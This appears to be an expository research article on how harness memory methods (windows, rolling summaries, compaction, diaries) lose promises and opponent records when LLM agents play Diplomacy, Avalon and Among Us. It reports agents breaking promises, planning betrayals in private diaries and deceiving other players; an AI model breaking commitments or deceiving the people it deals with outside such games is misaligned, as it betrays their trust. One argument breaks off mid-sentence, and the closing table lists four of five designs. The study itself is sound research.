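# How summaries and notes lose information when language agents play multi-round strategic games

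## What an agent has to remember in a multi-round game, and how it is stored

A language agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. Researchers have such agents play board games, bargaining games and games of deduction to study how they plan, cooperate and deceive. Many of these games last for dozens of rounds, and a late move often depends on something early, such as a promise or a vote. The model may have to choose that move without the original record of the early events, because software between the game and the model often cuts or summarizes the record first, or because the agent works from notes it wrote itself.

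This makes bad play hard to interpret. When an agent breaks a promise, its move alone doesn't show whether it decided to break the promise or the promise was missing from the text it was working from.

### The games

Four games come up repeatedly in this research.

In Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of the European powers before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centers. A player wins by controlling 18 of them. The players negotiate before every turn, but under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) they don't have to do what they say they will. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Every unit has the same strength, so taking a defended province requires support from other units, which may belong to another player.

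Avalon is a hidden-role game in which players have to work out who is on which side. The evil players know one another, but Merlin is the only good player who knows who is evil. Each round, a leader proposes a team for a quest, everyone votes openly on the team, and its members secretly pass or fail the quest. Evil wins after three failed quests or, according to the rules on Dized's *The Resistance*, after five rejected teams in one round. Good wins after three successful quests unless evil's assassin then identifies Merlin.

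Werewolf, also known as Mafia, has the same split between an informed minority and an uninformed majority. At night the werewolves kill a villager, and by day the survivors debate and vote to eliminate a suspect. The game ends when the werewolves are all dead or equal the villagers in number. Many versions add a seer, who learns one player's side each night.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time in each round whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting scores more in any single round, but players can sustain cooperation through how they respond to each other's past moves.

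### What play requires

The game state is everything about a game's past and present that is relevant to the next decision. Some of it is visible on the current board, and the rest exists only in earlier messages, earlier moves or the agent's earlier reasoning.

| What the agent needs | Example | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Public position | Units on the Diplomacy map, quests won and lost in Avalon | The board |
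| Resource counts | Supply centers, money, goods to trade | The board, if the game shows all holdings; otherwise past trades and talk |
| Its own commitments | "I will leave Burgundy" | Past talk only |
| Other players' commitments | "I will support you into Belgium" | Past talk only |
| Opponent records | How often Germany has kept its word | Past moves compared with past talk |
| Who said what | Which player first accused the seer | Past talk only |
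| Private plans | An attack on an ally, two turns from now | The agent's own earlier reasoning or notes |

A commitment here means a promise or accepted offer together with its terms: who owes what to whom, when, and on what condition. An opponent record is what an agent retains about another player's past actions and statements. It needs both to be useful, because a log of orders shows that a German army entered Burgundy, but only the messages show that Germany had promised to stay out.

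Even the top rows of the table depend on history more than they seem to. In Diplomacy, a power keeps a supply center after its unit leaves, until another power's unit occupies it at the end of a fall turn. The units' positions alone therefore don't show who owns each center, so the boxed game includes control markers. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has no board, only the list of past choices.

Private plans are the easiest to lose because no other player has heard them or can remind the agent of them. Some systems also delete the text in which the model worked them out. For example, Anthropic's *Context editing* lets developers clear the model's "thinking" from earlier turns.

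### How the harness carries the game forward

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state*, each text generation request to a model is "independent and stateless". A model that has just played round 3 therefore has no record of it in round 4 unless the harness includes one in the text of the new request. The harness is the software around a model that assembles the model's input at each step and turns its output into moves.

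Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the resulting loop as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, such as this season's map and messages. The operation $R$ reads what seems relevant from the memory $M_t$, and the model $\pi$ combines it with the current goals $g_t$ to produce an action $a_t$. Then $U$ writes the next memory from the old one, the input, the action, the game's response $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$. Information can go missing at either operation, for example when $U$ doesn't record a promise or $R$ doesn't retrieve it. Du also points out that decisions shaped by memory determine what enters it next, so one bad entry can do damage for many steps.

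The simplest version of $U$ keeps the full history, so storage loses no information. At each step, the harness sends the model the complete transcript, then appends the model's reply and the new events. But the transcript has to fit into the context window, the maximum text a model can take in at one call. OpenAI counts the model's reply and reasoning against the same limit.

Games used to reach that limit quickly. In *AvalonBench*, Light, Cai and colleagues (2023) estimated that five players who each speak two sentences per round could produce 5,000 words of dialogue in a game of Avalon, and judged such histories too long for GPT-3.5-turbo. Two years later, GPT-5 accepted up to 272,000 tokens (word fragments) of input, according to OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025). Most games of Avalon would now fit many times over. Cost and recall are still reasons to shorten the record. The provider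 bills the old tokens again at every call, and Du cites findings that models recall material in the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end.

The crudest way to shorten an agent's history is to keep only the most recent rounds. OpenAI's implementation adds the new messages, finds the Nth most recent user message, and deletes everything before it. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a customer reports a blinking red light on a laptop, then an overheating MacBook, then sends three more messages. With N set to 3, the stored history begins with "Firmware v1.0.3; still failing", and both earlier reports are gone. A Diplomacy harness that kept three seasons of messages would delete those from spring 1901 as soon as fall 1902 began, including any in which players had agreed to an alliance.

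A rolling summary tries to keep the distant past in condensed form. Light and colleagues define theirs recursively:

$$\text{Summary}_t = \text{LLM}(\text{Summary}_{t-1}, \text{Minutes}_t, \text{Outcome}_t)$$

When a round of Avalon ends, the harness gives the model the rules, the player's role, the previous summary, the minutes of that round's discussion and the outcome of the quest, and prompts it to write a new summary. In the next round, the model acts on that summary and the current discussion, without seeing the older minutes again. The model therefore has one chance to take a statement from the minutes into the summary, and the statement lasts only if every later rewrite keeps it. Du calls the gradual loss of rare details "summarization drift". In Du's hypothetical example, an instruction from day one never to call the production database directly survives the first compression but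 is gone by the third.

Compaction replaces a long transcript with a shorter text from which the agent continues. It is usually triggered by length, whereas a rolling summary is scheduled by rounds. AWS's *Compaction* describes the process for Claude models on Amazon's cloud. When the input passes a threshold, the system generates a summary, puts it into a special block and lets the model continue from there. On later requests, it drops everything before the block. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide from Anthropic, calls the method "lossy by design" and notes that a second compaction folds the first summary into the new one. Over a long enough game, compaction therefore becomes a rolling summary updated at irregular intervals.

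Developers have some control over the loss. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, they can choose when to compact, keep the latest turns word for word and write their own summarization prompt. The prompt matters a good deal for games. An older default prompt from Anthropic, now deprecated, included an instruction to preserve "any promises made to the user". That suits an assistant with one user, but a Diplomacy player also needs the promises it received and those it overheard. OpenAI returns the compacted text as an encrypted item that people can't read, so a researcher has to infer its contents from the model's next messages or actions.

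A reflection is a model's saved interpretation of an event. The harness prompts the model to interpret what happened, saves the answer and shows it again in later rounds. Du traces the idea to two systems from 2023: Reflexion, whose agents wrote critiques of their own failed attempts, and Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 characters. In a game, the saved text might be "Germany is unreliable". This is short and easy to act on, but it can remain in memory after the messages it was based on are gone, and the agent then can't check whether the judgment was fair.

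A notebook is a file that the agent itself writes, edits and later rereads. The model issues a command to create, change or delete text, and the harness carries it out and stores the file outside the context window. After a reset, the agent reads the file and continues. Unlike in the methods above, the agent decides what to record and when. A fixed rule can force a summary every round, but an agent with a notebook may not write down a promise that seemed unimportant at the time. Harnesses can combine the two. The evaluation software behind *Compaction*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can have a model save important material to files before the transcript is compacted.

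Finally, the game engine stores part of the state, so the model doesn't have to. The engine resolves the orders, updates the position and passes it to the harness, which turns it into text for the next call. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this translation layer the perception interface. Unit positions supplied this way don't pick up errors from round to round, but the text includes only what the designers chose to pass on. In AvalonBench's basic setup, for example, the language models received quest results but no history of votes, although votes in Avalon are public.

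### Memory errors, and a promise about Burgundy

An invented deal in Diplomacy shows what can go wrong. In spring 1902, the pieces stand as in the sample game that Renegade Game Studios prints with its rules. France has an army in Burgundy and a fleet in Picardy. Germany has armies in Holland, the Ruhr and Munich. Belgium, a supply center within reach of both, is vacant. France promises to leave Burgundy empty in spring 1902 if Germany supports its move into Belgium, and Germany accepts. To carry out the deal, the French fleet moves from Picardy to Belgium, the German army in the Ruhr supports that move, and the French army withdraws from Burgundy to Paris.

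An omission is a missing fact, as when France's notes contain nothing about Burgundy. A distortion is an altered fact, such as a note that France will leave Picardy empty. A fabrication is a claim that was never true, such as a note that Germany also promised help against England.

Two special cases are the wrong speaker and the outdated fact. A wrong speaker is a distortion that keeps the content but changes the source, as when a note records that Germany promised to leave Burgundy although another player made the promise. In a hidden-role game this can invalidate a whole line of reasoning, because an accusation is evidence about the accuser as well as the accused. An outdated fact was correct when the agent stored it, but the later event that ended it is missing. If Germany pulls out of the deal ten minutes after accepting it, a note of its acceptance is still historically accurate, but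 the agent would be wrong to base its orders on it.

The storage method limits which errors can occur. A window only deletes messages, so it produces only omissions, though the deleted messages may include ones that explained those that remain. When a model writes the memory, all the errors are possible, and OpenAI's guide warns that a bad fact in a summary can "poison" later behavior. The guide's sample prompt tries to prevent this by telling the model to keep the most recent update when updates conflict and to mark uncertain facts as unverified.

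Now suppose the French agent summarizes the talks in one line, "France and Germany will cooperate over Belgium", while the German agent has the full terms. The French summary is true, but it omits nearly everything France needs to write its orders, and each missing term could lead to a different mistake.

- *Who moves into Belgium.* The French agent takes cooperation to mean helping Germany in, keeps its fleet in Picardy and orders its army to support a German move from Holland. Germany has ordered support for the French fleet. A support order has to match the move that the other unit actually makes, so both supports fail and Belgium stays vacant.
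- *What Germany owes.* The French agent doesn't know that a German army will back its fleet. It sees an English fleet in the North Sea that could contest Belgium, judges the move too weak and calls it off, which wastes support it had already bargained for.
- *What France owes.* With no mention of Burgundy, the army stays there and supports the fleet. That is a sensible order, and the French player in the rulebook's sample game gives exactly the same one. But Germany, counting on an empty Burgundy, may have sent its Munich army elsewhere, and now has a French army one step from an undefended supply center. To Germany this looks like a planned betrayal.
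- *The condition.* Late in the talks Germany mentions that it needs the Ruhr army for something else. An agent that remembered the "if" would know that the deal was off and would use its own army in Burgundy to support the fleet. The agent with the one-line summary still counts on cooperation and sends the fleet alone, and the English fleet blocks it with an equal force.
- *The date.* Say that spring went as agreed and France holds Belgium. The line carries no date, so in fall 1902 it still reads as current, and the French agent leaves its fleet there without support. Germany attacks from Holland with support from the Ruhr, two against one, and takes the center in the season when ownership changes hands. Germany has broken no promise, since the deal covered only the spring. The French agent may well record a betrayal anyway, and go into 1903 with a false opponent record.

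## What game theory and information theory predict about play with a lossy memory

The French agent's one-line summary hurt France because it left out details that would have changed France's orders. If it had left out only details that didn't affect those orders, France could have played as well from the summary as from the full talks. Game theorists and statisticians have studied this kind of loss since the 1950s, mostly for ideal players who always choose the best action.

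### When a summary is sufficient

A summary is sufficient if it leaves the best next action unchanged. If $h$ is the full history, $s(h)$ the summary and $u$ the agent's final payoff, this means that for every history

$$\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid s(h), a] \subseteq \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid h, a]$$

Any action that looks best to an agent with only the summary would also look best to an agent with the full record.

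How much a sufficient summary must contain depends on the strategy and the opponent. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who follows it needs to remember only that move, however long the game lasts. But if the opponent defects in every tenth round, a player who remembers only the last move cannot predict the defections. Older moves help the player work out what kind of opponent this is, and they stay useful until the player has done so.

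A conditional promise needs more, because its parties, its terms and its date can each change an order, as the deal over Burgundy showed.

A rolling summary also has to keep more than the next action requires, because the model writes every later summary from it. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) defines what a memory must keep for the rest of the task. Two histories are equivalent if they require the same outputs whatever happens next. A memory can merge equivalent histories but has to keep all others apart, so if there are $N_t$ groups of equivalent histories at step $t$, it needs at least $\log_2 N_t$ bits. In the paper's example, an agent has explored a software bug in one of six ways and now only has to name the file to edit and the type of date to return. The six histories lead to only four different answers, so two bits are enough.

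The same count works for Diplomacy. Suppose France knows that exactly one of the six other powers has offered it support into Belgium, either for spring or for fall, and either outright or in return for leaving Burgundy. That makes 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 possibilities. If each requires different play at some point, France needs to remember $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits, less than it takes to store one letter of plain text. Even a very short summary has room for that, but it is hard to know while writing it which few bits will matter.

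Mehrotra and colleagues saw this in experiments with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6. In one task, a step could depend on any of 16 earlier results, and the memory had room for all of them. Accuracy was 93% when the memory kept exactly the last 16 results, but 41% when it discarded the result that had gone unused the longest.

In the standard decision-theory model of a lone decision-maker who can't observe the whole state of the world, it is enough to remember a belief state, which is a probability for every possible state. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives the formal conditions. A belief state is a natural candidate for a sufficient summary in hidden-role games, and it is updated like a rolling summary, since the new belief depends only on the old belief, the last action and the new observation. In a Werewolf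 game with seven players and two werewolves, an outside observer would need only 21 probabilities, one for each possible pair of werewolves. A player also needs a record of who accused whom, which those probabilities don't contain, because the others react to what the player says and the player has to point to past accusations to persuade them.

### Blackwell's result and its limits

Suppose an agent could choose between a transcript and a summary of it. For an ideal single decision-maker, a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell settles which is better. Tamuz (2026), in the lecture notes *The Value and Cost of Information*, states it in terms of garbling. A signal $s'$ is a garbling of a signal $s$ if someone could produce it from $s$ without learning anything more about the world:

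$$s' = f(s, r)$$

Here $r$ is random noise that is independent of the truth. A model-written summary fits this definition if the transcript is the model's only source of information about the game. Then $s$ is the transcript, $f$ is the summarizing model and $r$ is the randomness in its sampling.

Blackwell's theorem states that one signal is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed an earlier restriction to signals with finitely many outcomes. One direction of the theorem holds because an agent with the transcript could write the summary itself and act on that, so having the transcript can't leave it worse off. Suppose Germany is as likely to attack as not, and the transcript lets France predict correctly 80% of the time. If the summary reverses the prediction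 in a quarter of cases, France is right only 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the time when it acts on the summary.

Conversely, if nobody could recover the transcript's information from the summary, the summary is strictly worse for some decision. A summary can be sufficient for the decisions its writer had in mind and still fail on one that comes up later. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, tested something close to this with GPT-5.6-Luna. When the question was hidden from the model that prepared the notes, accuracy fell from 92% to 78% on questions about long conversations, from 94% to 82% on updated facts, and from 74% to 56% on chains of revised facts. A Diplomacy agent that summarizes the spring talks has a similar problem, since it doesn't yet know what it will have to decide in the fall.

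The theorem assumes a reader who makes perfect use of the information it has, which language models don't do. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), four models answered 99% of the simplest questions correctly when the median prompt had 133 tokens, but 86% when it had 2,604. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a few hundred tokens of distracting text could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer prompts cut it by half. Accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems. The *LEAPS* (2026) benchmark, which tested models including Gemma-4 and Kimi-Linear, comes closest to what a long game demands. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, recall of stated facts held up fairly well, but tracking of a changing state got steadily worse. Performance on the benchmark fell by as much as 80% over that range.

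A summary can help a model even though it contains less information. It shortens the input and includes conclusions the model would otherwise have to work out, such as who owns each supply center after twelve seasons of orders. Whether these benefits outweigh the lost facts depends on the model and the game, and can't be determined from Blackwell's theorem.

The theorem also covers only one decision-maker. In a game, other players respond to what they believe a player knows, and a player can gain when others know it lacks information. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, describe Alice, who is deciding whether to let an investment bot called Bobble handle her money. She begins with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a small compensation. If it cheats afterwards, it keeps everything. A Bobble that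 can't remember whether the trial is over does best by behaving honestly throughout, because cheating would probably get it caught in the trial. Alice knows this, so she trusts it and both profit. A Bobble with perfect memory would wait for the trial to end and then take the money. Alice foresees that and walks away, which leaves both worse off.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects to this kind of comparison. It sets two different games side by side, one in which everyone knows the player is better informed and one in which everyone knows it isn't. Neyman argues that both situations should be parts of one larger game, and proves that a player who alone becomes better informed is then never worse off in equilibrium. I think the two results are compatible: -->

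## What published game arenas let their agents remember

In a game arena, a platform where agents play against one another, the prompts that researchers write determine what the agents can remember. A prompt template is a text with slots that the arena's software fills at each step with information such as the board and recent messages. A fact without its own slot can reach the agent only inside other text, such as a summary the agent wrote earlier. Published templates therefore show what an agent could have known when it moved, but not how often a missing fact changed the move.

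### One turn in a Diplomacy harness

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness that lets ordinary chat models play the full game, including negotiations, without special training. *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (Duffy, 2025) describes an early version that overloaded the models with lists of every territory, unit and possible move, which grew longer each turn. Games froze, and the models made random and often illegal moves. In response, the team rewrote the position in plain text and gave the models relationship scores, private diaries, and summaries of each turn that the system generated from the diaries.

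The invented deal, an empty Burgundy in return for German support into Belgium, shows what happens to a promise in this harness.

In the benchmark games, the models negotiate for three rounds before ordering their units. All seven write at the same time, so nobody can answer a message until the next round. If France makes an offer in round one and Germany accepts it in round two, Germany can still pull out in round three, and France will find out too late to reply.

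After a round of negotiation, each model summarizes the talks for its own later use. The harness gives it the board, its private diary, the round's messages, its goals and its current view of every other power. The model returns a summary of the negotiations, its intentions for the coming orders, and updated relationships and goals. The intentions must list the moves it agreed to and state whether it plans to carry them out.

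The model is prompted to give the key outcomes and agreements "concisely". The prompt has no separate fields for who owes what, by when or on what condition, so those terms are recorded only if the model happens to include them. A French agent could follow the instructions by writing "agreed with Germany on Belgium", which leaves out all of those terms.

To get the model's orders, the harness builds a new prompt. It contains the position of every unit and the supply centers each power holds, both supplied by the game engine. It also contains a list of possible orders, an order history showing what every power ordered on previous turns and what resulted, the model's goals and relationships, and its recent diary entries. The template has no slot named for the negotiation summary, so the summary presumably arrives as a diary entry.

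If the model's answer is late or invalid, the harness prompts it again, and if the retry also fails, it orders the units to hold. The French army would then stay in Burgundy, and Germany would see a broken promise even though the French agent remembered it and tried to keep it. Such failures are plausible, since the engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders in the benchmark, depending on the model.

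The fall order prompt doesn't include the messages the powers sent each other in spring. The French agent can still see from the order history that a German army supported its fleet, but it can find what it promised in return only in its diary and goals.

### Whether the messages reach the order prompt

The published prompts conflict on how much of the negotiation the model sees when it chooses its orders. The summary prompt warns the model that "You will not see the full negotiation log in the order decision phase" and tells it to pass the key information to its "future self" in the summary. But the game context template, which according to its caption is also used in the order prompt, ends with a slot labeled "Messages This Round".

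The later version of *Democratizing Diplomacy*, published at the AAAI conference (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026), doesn't resolve the conflict because it omits the prompts. The harness may leave the slot empty when it prompts the model for orders. It may fill the slot with only the last of the three rounds, in which case both texts are accurate, since the model gets some messages but not the full log. Or it may include all the messages, and the warning is left over from an earlier design. The logged prompts from a game would show which is true.

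What the slot holds makes a large difference in the Burgundy example. If it holds all the messages, a poor summary does little harm within the same turn, and an agent that stays in Burgundy could see its promise when it decided to stay. If the slot is empty, the agent writing the orders knows about the promise only through its own summary. If the slot holds only the last round of messages, the French agent might read that Germany "can't do it after all" without seeing the offer that the message refers to.

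### Five labels for an opponent

The harness also has each model sort the other powers into five categories: enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly and ally. Each label is a very short reflection that can carry at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits per opponent, half of what the simplified example in the previous section needed for a single offer of support. "Neutral" can describe a power that France has never dealt with, or one that has kept four promises and broken four.

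Labels also change for reasons unrelated to an opponent's conduct. In games between models from 2025, nearly all models, with the exception of Claude Opus 4, rated the other powers lower as their own supply centers increased. Duffy and colleagues found that the other powers' opinions of the growing player stayed closer to neutral, so the growing player was often the first to regard the other as an enemy. That judgment may have been right, because a player close to 18 centers has to take the rest from someone. But the label then reflects the player's own plans as much as anything the other power did, and a diary entry based on it could describe a reliable neighbor as hostile.

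The two sides of a relationship often disagreed as well. GPT-4o rated the other power lower than that power rated it in more than 40% of relationships, while Llama-4-Maverick rated the other power higher in 40%. Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek matched the other side's rating in 60% to 70% of cases. One power can have good reason to distrust another that trusts it, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a memory error.

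### How often the agents broke promises

Duffy and colleagues also measured how reliably four models kept their promises. Each model played France in eight games. One instance of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages. If several passages might be promises, it chose the one it was most confident about. A second instance compared the promises with the next set of orders and judged whether each one was kept or broken. Doing nothing counted as breaking a promise to act.

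On average, Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between. The rates varied much more by type of promise:

| Model | Non-aggression or protection | Staying out of a conflict | Joint attack | Supporting another power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
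| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The judging adds uncertainty of its own. On a sample of 50 messages, three GPT-4o judges agreed 84% of the time, which gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. An agreement of 84% and a kappa of 0.5 imply that the judges would have agreed 68% of the time by chance. The judges were also all GPT-4o, run at three temperatures (a setting that controls randomness), so the check measures how consistent GPT-4o is with itself, not how often it is right.

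The definition of a promise was also broad. The first judge's instructions covered implicit agreements that begin with "Let's" or "We should", so a proposal that Germany never accepted could count. They also covered conditional promises, but the second judge had to rule on the sender's later actions with no explicit step for checking whether the condition had been met. If Germany withdraws its support and France therefore stays in Burgundy, the judge might record a betrayal.

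Even if the judging were perfect, these rates couldn't distinguish betrayal from forgetting. The second judge's prompt includes the promises and the orders, but not the summary or diary the model used to choose those orders. When the judge finds a broken promise, it has to describe the break as made under pressure, opportunistic, strategic or chaotic, with no option for forgetting. The verdict on Burgundy would be the same whether France had planned an attack, its summary had left out the promise, or its order to withdraw had been invalid.

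Duffy and colleagues suggest that the breakdown by type arises because the models understand how much a promise restricts them, and break the most restrictive ones. Forgetting could also explain it. A model that has forgotten a promise to stay out of a conflict can still keep it by accident, but a promise of support requires the right unit to support the right move on the right turn. The harness makes support harder still, because its list of possible orders includes supports for the model's own units but not for those of other powers. The prompt tells the model to work those out from the map.

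The results give some support to this second explanation. All four models broke between 60% and 78% of their promises of joint attack or support. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Kimi-K2 broke both types at similar rates but differed widely on promises to leave someone alone. Kimi-K2 promised joint attacks more often, but that explains little of the gap between the two models. With Gemini's mix of promises, it would still have broken about 48% of them. The high rates for joint attack and support could come from an obstacle all four models share, such as a vague summary or a difficult order, or from a shared habit of promising too much.

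Forgetting probably doesn't explain most of the broken promises. The judge checked only the orders that came right after the talks, so an agent had to remember a promise for just one turn. Promises from earlier years, which an agent is more likely to have forgotten, didn't count. Models also break their word in one-round games, where they have nothing to forget. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that nine models departed from announced actions in about 57% of scenarios in such games. In the repeated games of *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents that broke a commitment had usually described the break in a private plan beforehand.

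An agent's diary doesn't always show whether it remembered an agreement when it attacked, as one of Duffy and colleagues' examples illustrates. In fall 1906, Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded that Italy, played by Devstral-Small, pull two armies back, and offered to discuss a demilitarized zone in return. Italy complied, but France invaded in spring 1908. France wrote in its diary that the army in Tuscany was "positioned to threaten Italy" and that a move to Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings. France clearly planned the attack. But the quoted entry doesn't mention the agreement, so we can't tell from it whether France still knew, three turns later, that it had one.

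### Evidence that agents can do better with less history

The same project found that leaving out part of the record can help. Duffy and colleagues tested prompts by replaying a single turn many times and changing only the prompt. Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, controlled all seven powers. They had noticed that orders from earlier turns tended to influence the models' new ones. When they removed the order history from the order prompt, the share of orders that succeeded clearly rose.

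The order history is half of an opponent record. Without it, the French agent has only its own diary and labels for judging whether Germany kept its word. Replaying one turn can't show the harm, which comes later, when the agent trusts the wrong neighbor. The measure can't show it either, because an order counts as successful if the engine can carry it out, whether or not it keeps a promise or serves a plan.

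The benefit may also be specific to weak models. The researchers chose Devstral-Small because it made many errors and so had the most to gain. Most models gave invalid orders more often as the number of units increased, but o3 and o3-pro made almost no additional errors. A model that copes with a crowded board may not need the shorter prompt. Adding a second, compact list of the possible moves also helped, even though the prompt already contained all of them, so brevity does not fully explain the improvement. The best results came from a prompt that left out the history and added this list, an explanation of support orders and twelve examples.

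Better game scores wouldn't settle the question. The benchmark's score adds up the years a player survives, its supply centers and a bonus for an early win, but gives no points for keeping promises. In games without negotiation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021). With negotiation, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.79). The researchers had suspected that good relations put a player at a disadvantage by making it reluctant to attack allies. If they are right, an agent that forgot its alliances might score higher than one that remembered them.

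### Two other ways to carry Diplomacy talks forward

Other arenas keep the original words but limit how far back the record goes. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), the model that negotiates for a country receives the board, the most recent orders and the previous turn's dialogue with one other country. This design follows Cicero, Meta's 2022 Diplomacy agent, which also based its messages on the game state and the recent conversation.

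With this prompt, a French negotiator talking to Germany in fall 1902 could read the whole Burgundy deal from spring, including the condition. By spring 1903 the deal would be gone, and the template has no slot for notes. The prompt also leaves out what third parties said, so if England had warned France that Germany was planning an attack, the French agent wouldn't see the warning while talking to Germany. A summary might have kept the warning, at the risk of getting the details wrong.

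The AI company Softmax runs an arena with a longer record. Every turn, Claude receives the whole board, a table of who owns which center, two years of history, the messages sent to its power and its private notes. An agreement from spring 1902 might therefore still be on record the next year. However, the description mentions only messages received. If the prompt does leave out the messages a power sent, the French agent has to rely on its notes to remember a promise it made to Germany about Burgundy, even though the German agent can still read that promise.

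Softmax also builds some promises into the game. A player can attach a pledge to a message, such as to keep the peace, stay out of a province or support someone. The software checks whether the player keeps it, records a breach as a "stab" and marks it on the map, so no judge has to interpret the wording. This establishes that a pledge was broken, but not why. If a French agent pledged to stay out of Burgundy and broke the pledge because its notes were incomplete, the software would still record a stab.

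### Hidden-role games

AvalonBench leaves votes out of what its agents summarize after each quest. This was meant to make the comparison fair, because the rule-based bots they played against ignored votes. But it also deprives the agents of some of the best evidence in Avalon about players' hidden roles.

The paper's example of good play depends on knowing how each player voted. Players 1, 2 and 3 go on a quest, and one of them makes it fail. Player 3 points out that player 1 proposed the team and that players 1 and 2 voted for it, while players 0 and 3 voted against. Player 3 concludes that 1 and 2 are evil and suggests sending 0, 3 and 4 instead. The reasoning is so good that the assassin recognizes player 3 as Merlin. The agents in the benchmark could not have reasoned this way, because the harness never gave them the votes. This also put evil players at a disadvantage, because the bot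 that played Merlin voted according to what it knew, and an assassin with access to the votes could have identified it easily.

A low win rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has a memory problem. GPT-3.5 played 30 games as a loyal servant, a good player without special knowledge. It won 22.2% of them, while a rule-based bot in the same role won 38.2%. Yet GPT-3.5 identified other players' sides correctly 76.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the bot. It had enough information to identify its opponents but still made worse decisions. When the players weren't allowed to talk, its accuracy fell to 60.7% and its win rate to 11.1%. The discussion clearly mattered, so a summary that dropped much of it could hurt the agent's play. But Light and colleagues didn't run a version with the full transcript, so nobody can tell from these games how much the summaries hurt performance.

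Comparing two models doesn't isolate the effect of the summaries either, because each model wrote its own summaries and chose its own moves. Llama2-7B won 13.3% of its games as a servant, which could reflect poor summaries, poor play despite good summaries, or luck, since it played only 10 games.

Some blunders in AvalonBench happened even though the agent had the relevant information in its prompt, so lost history can't explain them. When GPT-3.5 controlled every player, evil players often gave themselves away in discussion. In one example, the assassin proposed a team and announced that it would make the quest fail, although the harness had included its role in the prompt, along with an instruction not to reveal it.

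In *AMONGAGENTS*, Chi, Mao and Tang (2024) built a text version of the video game *Among Us*, in which the crew of a spaceship completes tasks while a hidden impostor tries to kill them. Its agents update their memory much more often than those in AvalonBench. With every action, the model writes a "condensed memory" and a plan. The next prompt includes both, along with a fixed number of the agent's most recent observations and actions. An event therefore stays in its original form for a few steps, and the model has several chances to record it before it drops out of the prompt.

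The sample answer in the prompt sets a low standard for what to record. The agent is in the cafeteria with several other players when player 1 kills player 2, and it writes that it "saw Player 1 killed Player 2". This note keeps the most important fact but omits the time, the place and the other people present. Once the event drops out of the recent observations, a witness with this memory couldn't say where the murder happened or who could confirm it. During games, the researchers asked their agents where they had last seen each player, among other questions.

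Chi and colleagues also tested what happens when agents lose their earlier plans. They compared agents that could read the plan they had written on the previous step with agents that couldn't but still had their condensed memory of events. They ran 20 games for each setup using GPT-3.5-turbo, with four crew members and one impostor in each game.

When the model controlled every player, the crew won 13 of 20 games with access to earlier plans and 6 without. When only the crew used the model and the impostor moved at random, the crew won 14 with access and 8 without. Without their plans, crews completed all their tasks less often and ran out of time more often. Chi and colleagues suggest that the agents kept wandering the map with no clear aim. A crew member has to reach particular rooms, and long tasks take more than one step, so an agent that forgets where it was going loses time.

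Against a crew that moved at random, the impostor won 13 games with its plans and 16 without them. With so few games, the difference may be chance. Still, an impostor can attack whoever is in the room, which requires less planning than completing a list of tasks. The crew's result is the clearest evidence from these arenas that a missing text changed the outcome of games, though the text was a plan rather than a promise or a record of other players. GPT-3.5-turbo is also several generations old, and a newer model might rebuild a lost plan from its task list.

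Apart from the current position, the five designs pass on the following to the next decision:

| Design | Past moves | Past talk | The agent's own text | No slot for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy, Duffy and colleagues | Order history, with results | Possibly messages from the current turn | Recent diary entries, goals, five-step labels | Messages from earlier turns |
| Diplomacy, *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* | Most recent orders | Previous turn's dialogue with one country | None | Older dialogue, talks with other countries |
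| Diplomacy, Softmax | Two years of history, broken pledges | Messages received | Private notes | Moves from more than two years ago |
| Avalon, Light and colleagues | Quest results | Current round's discussion | Rolling summary | Votes, original wording of earlier discussions |
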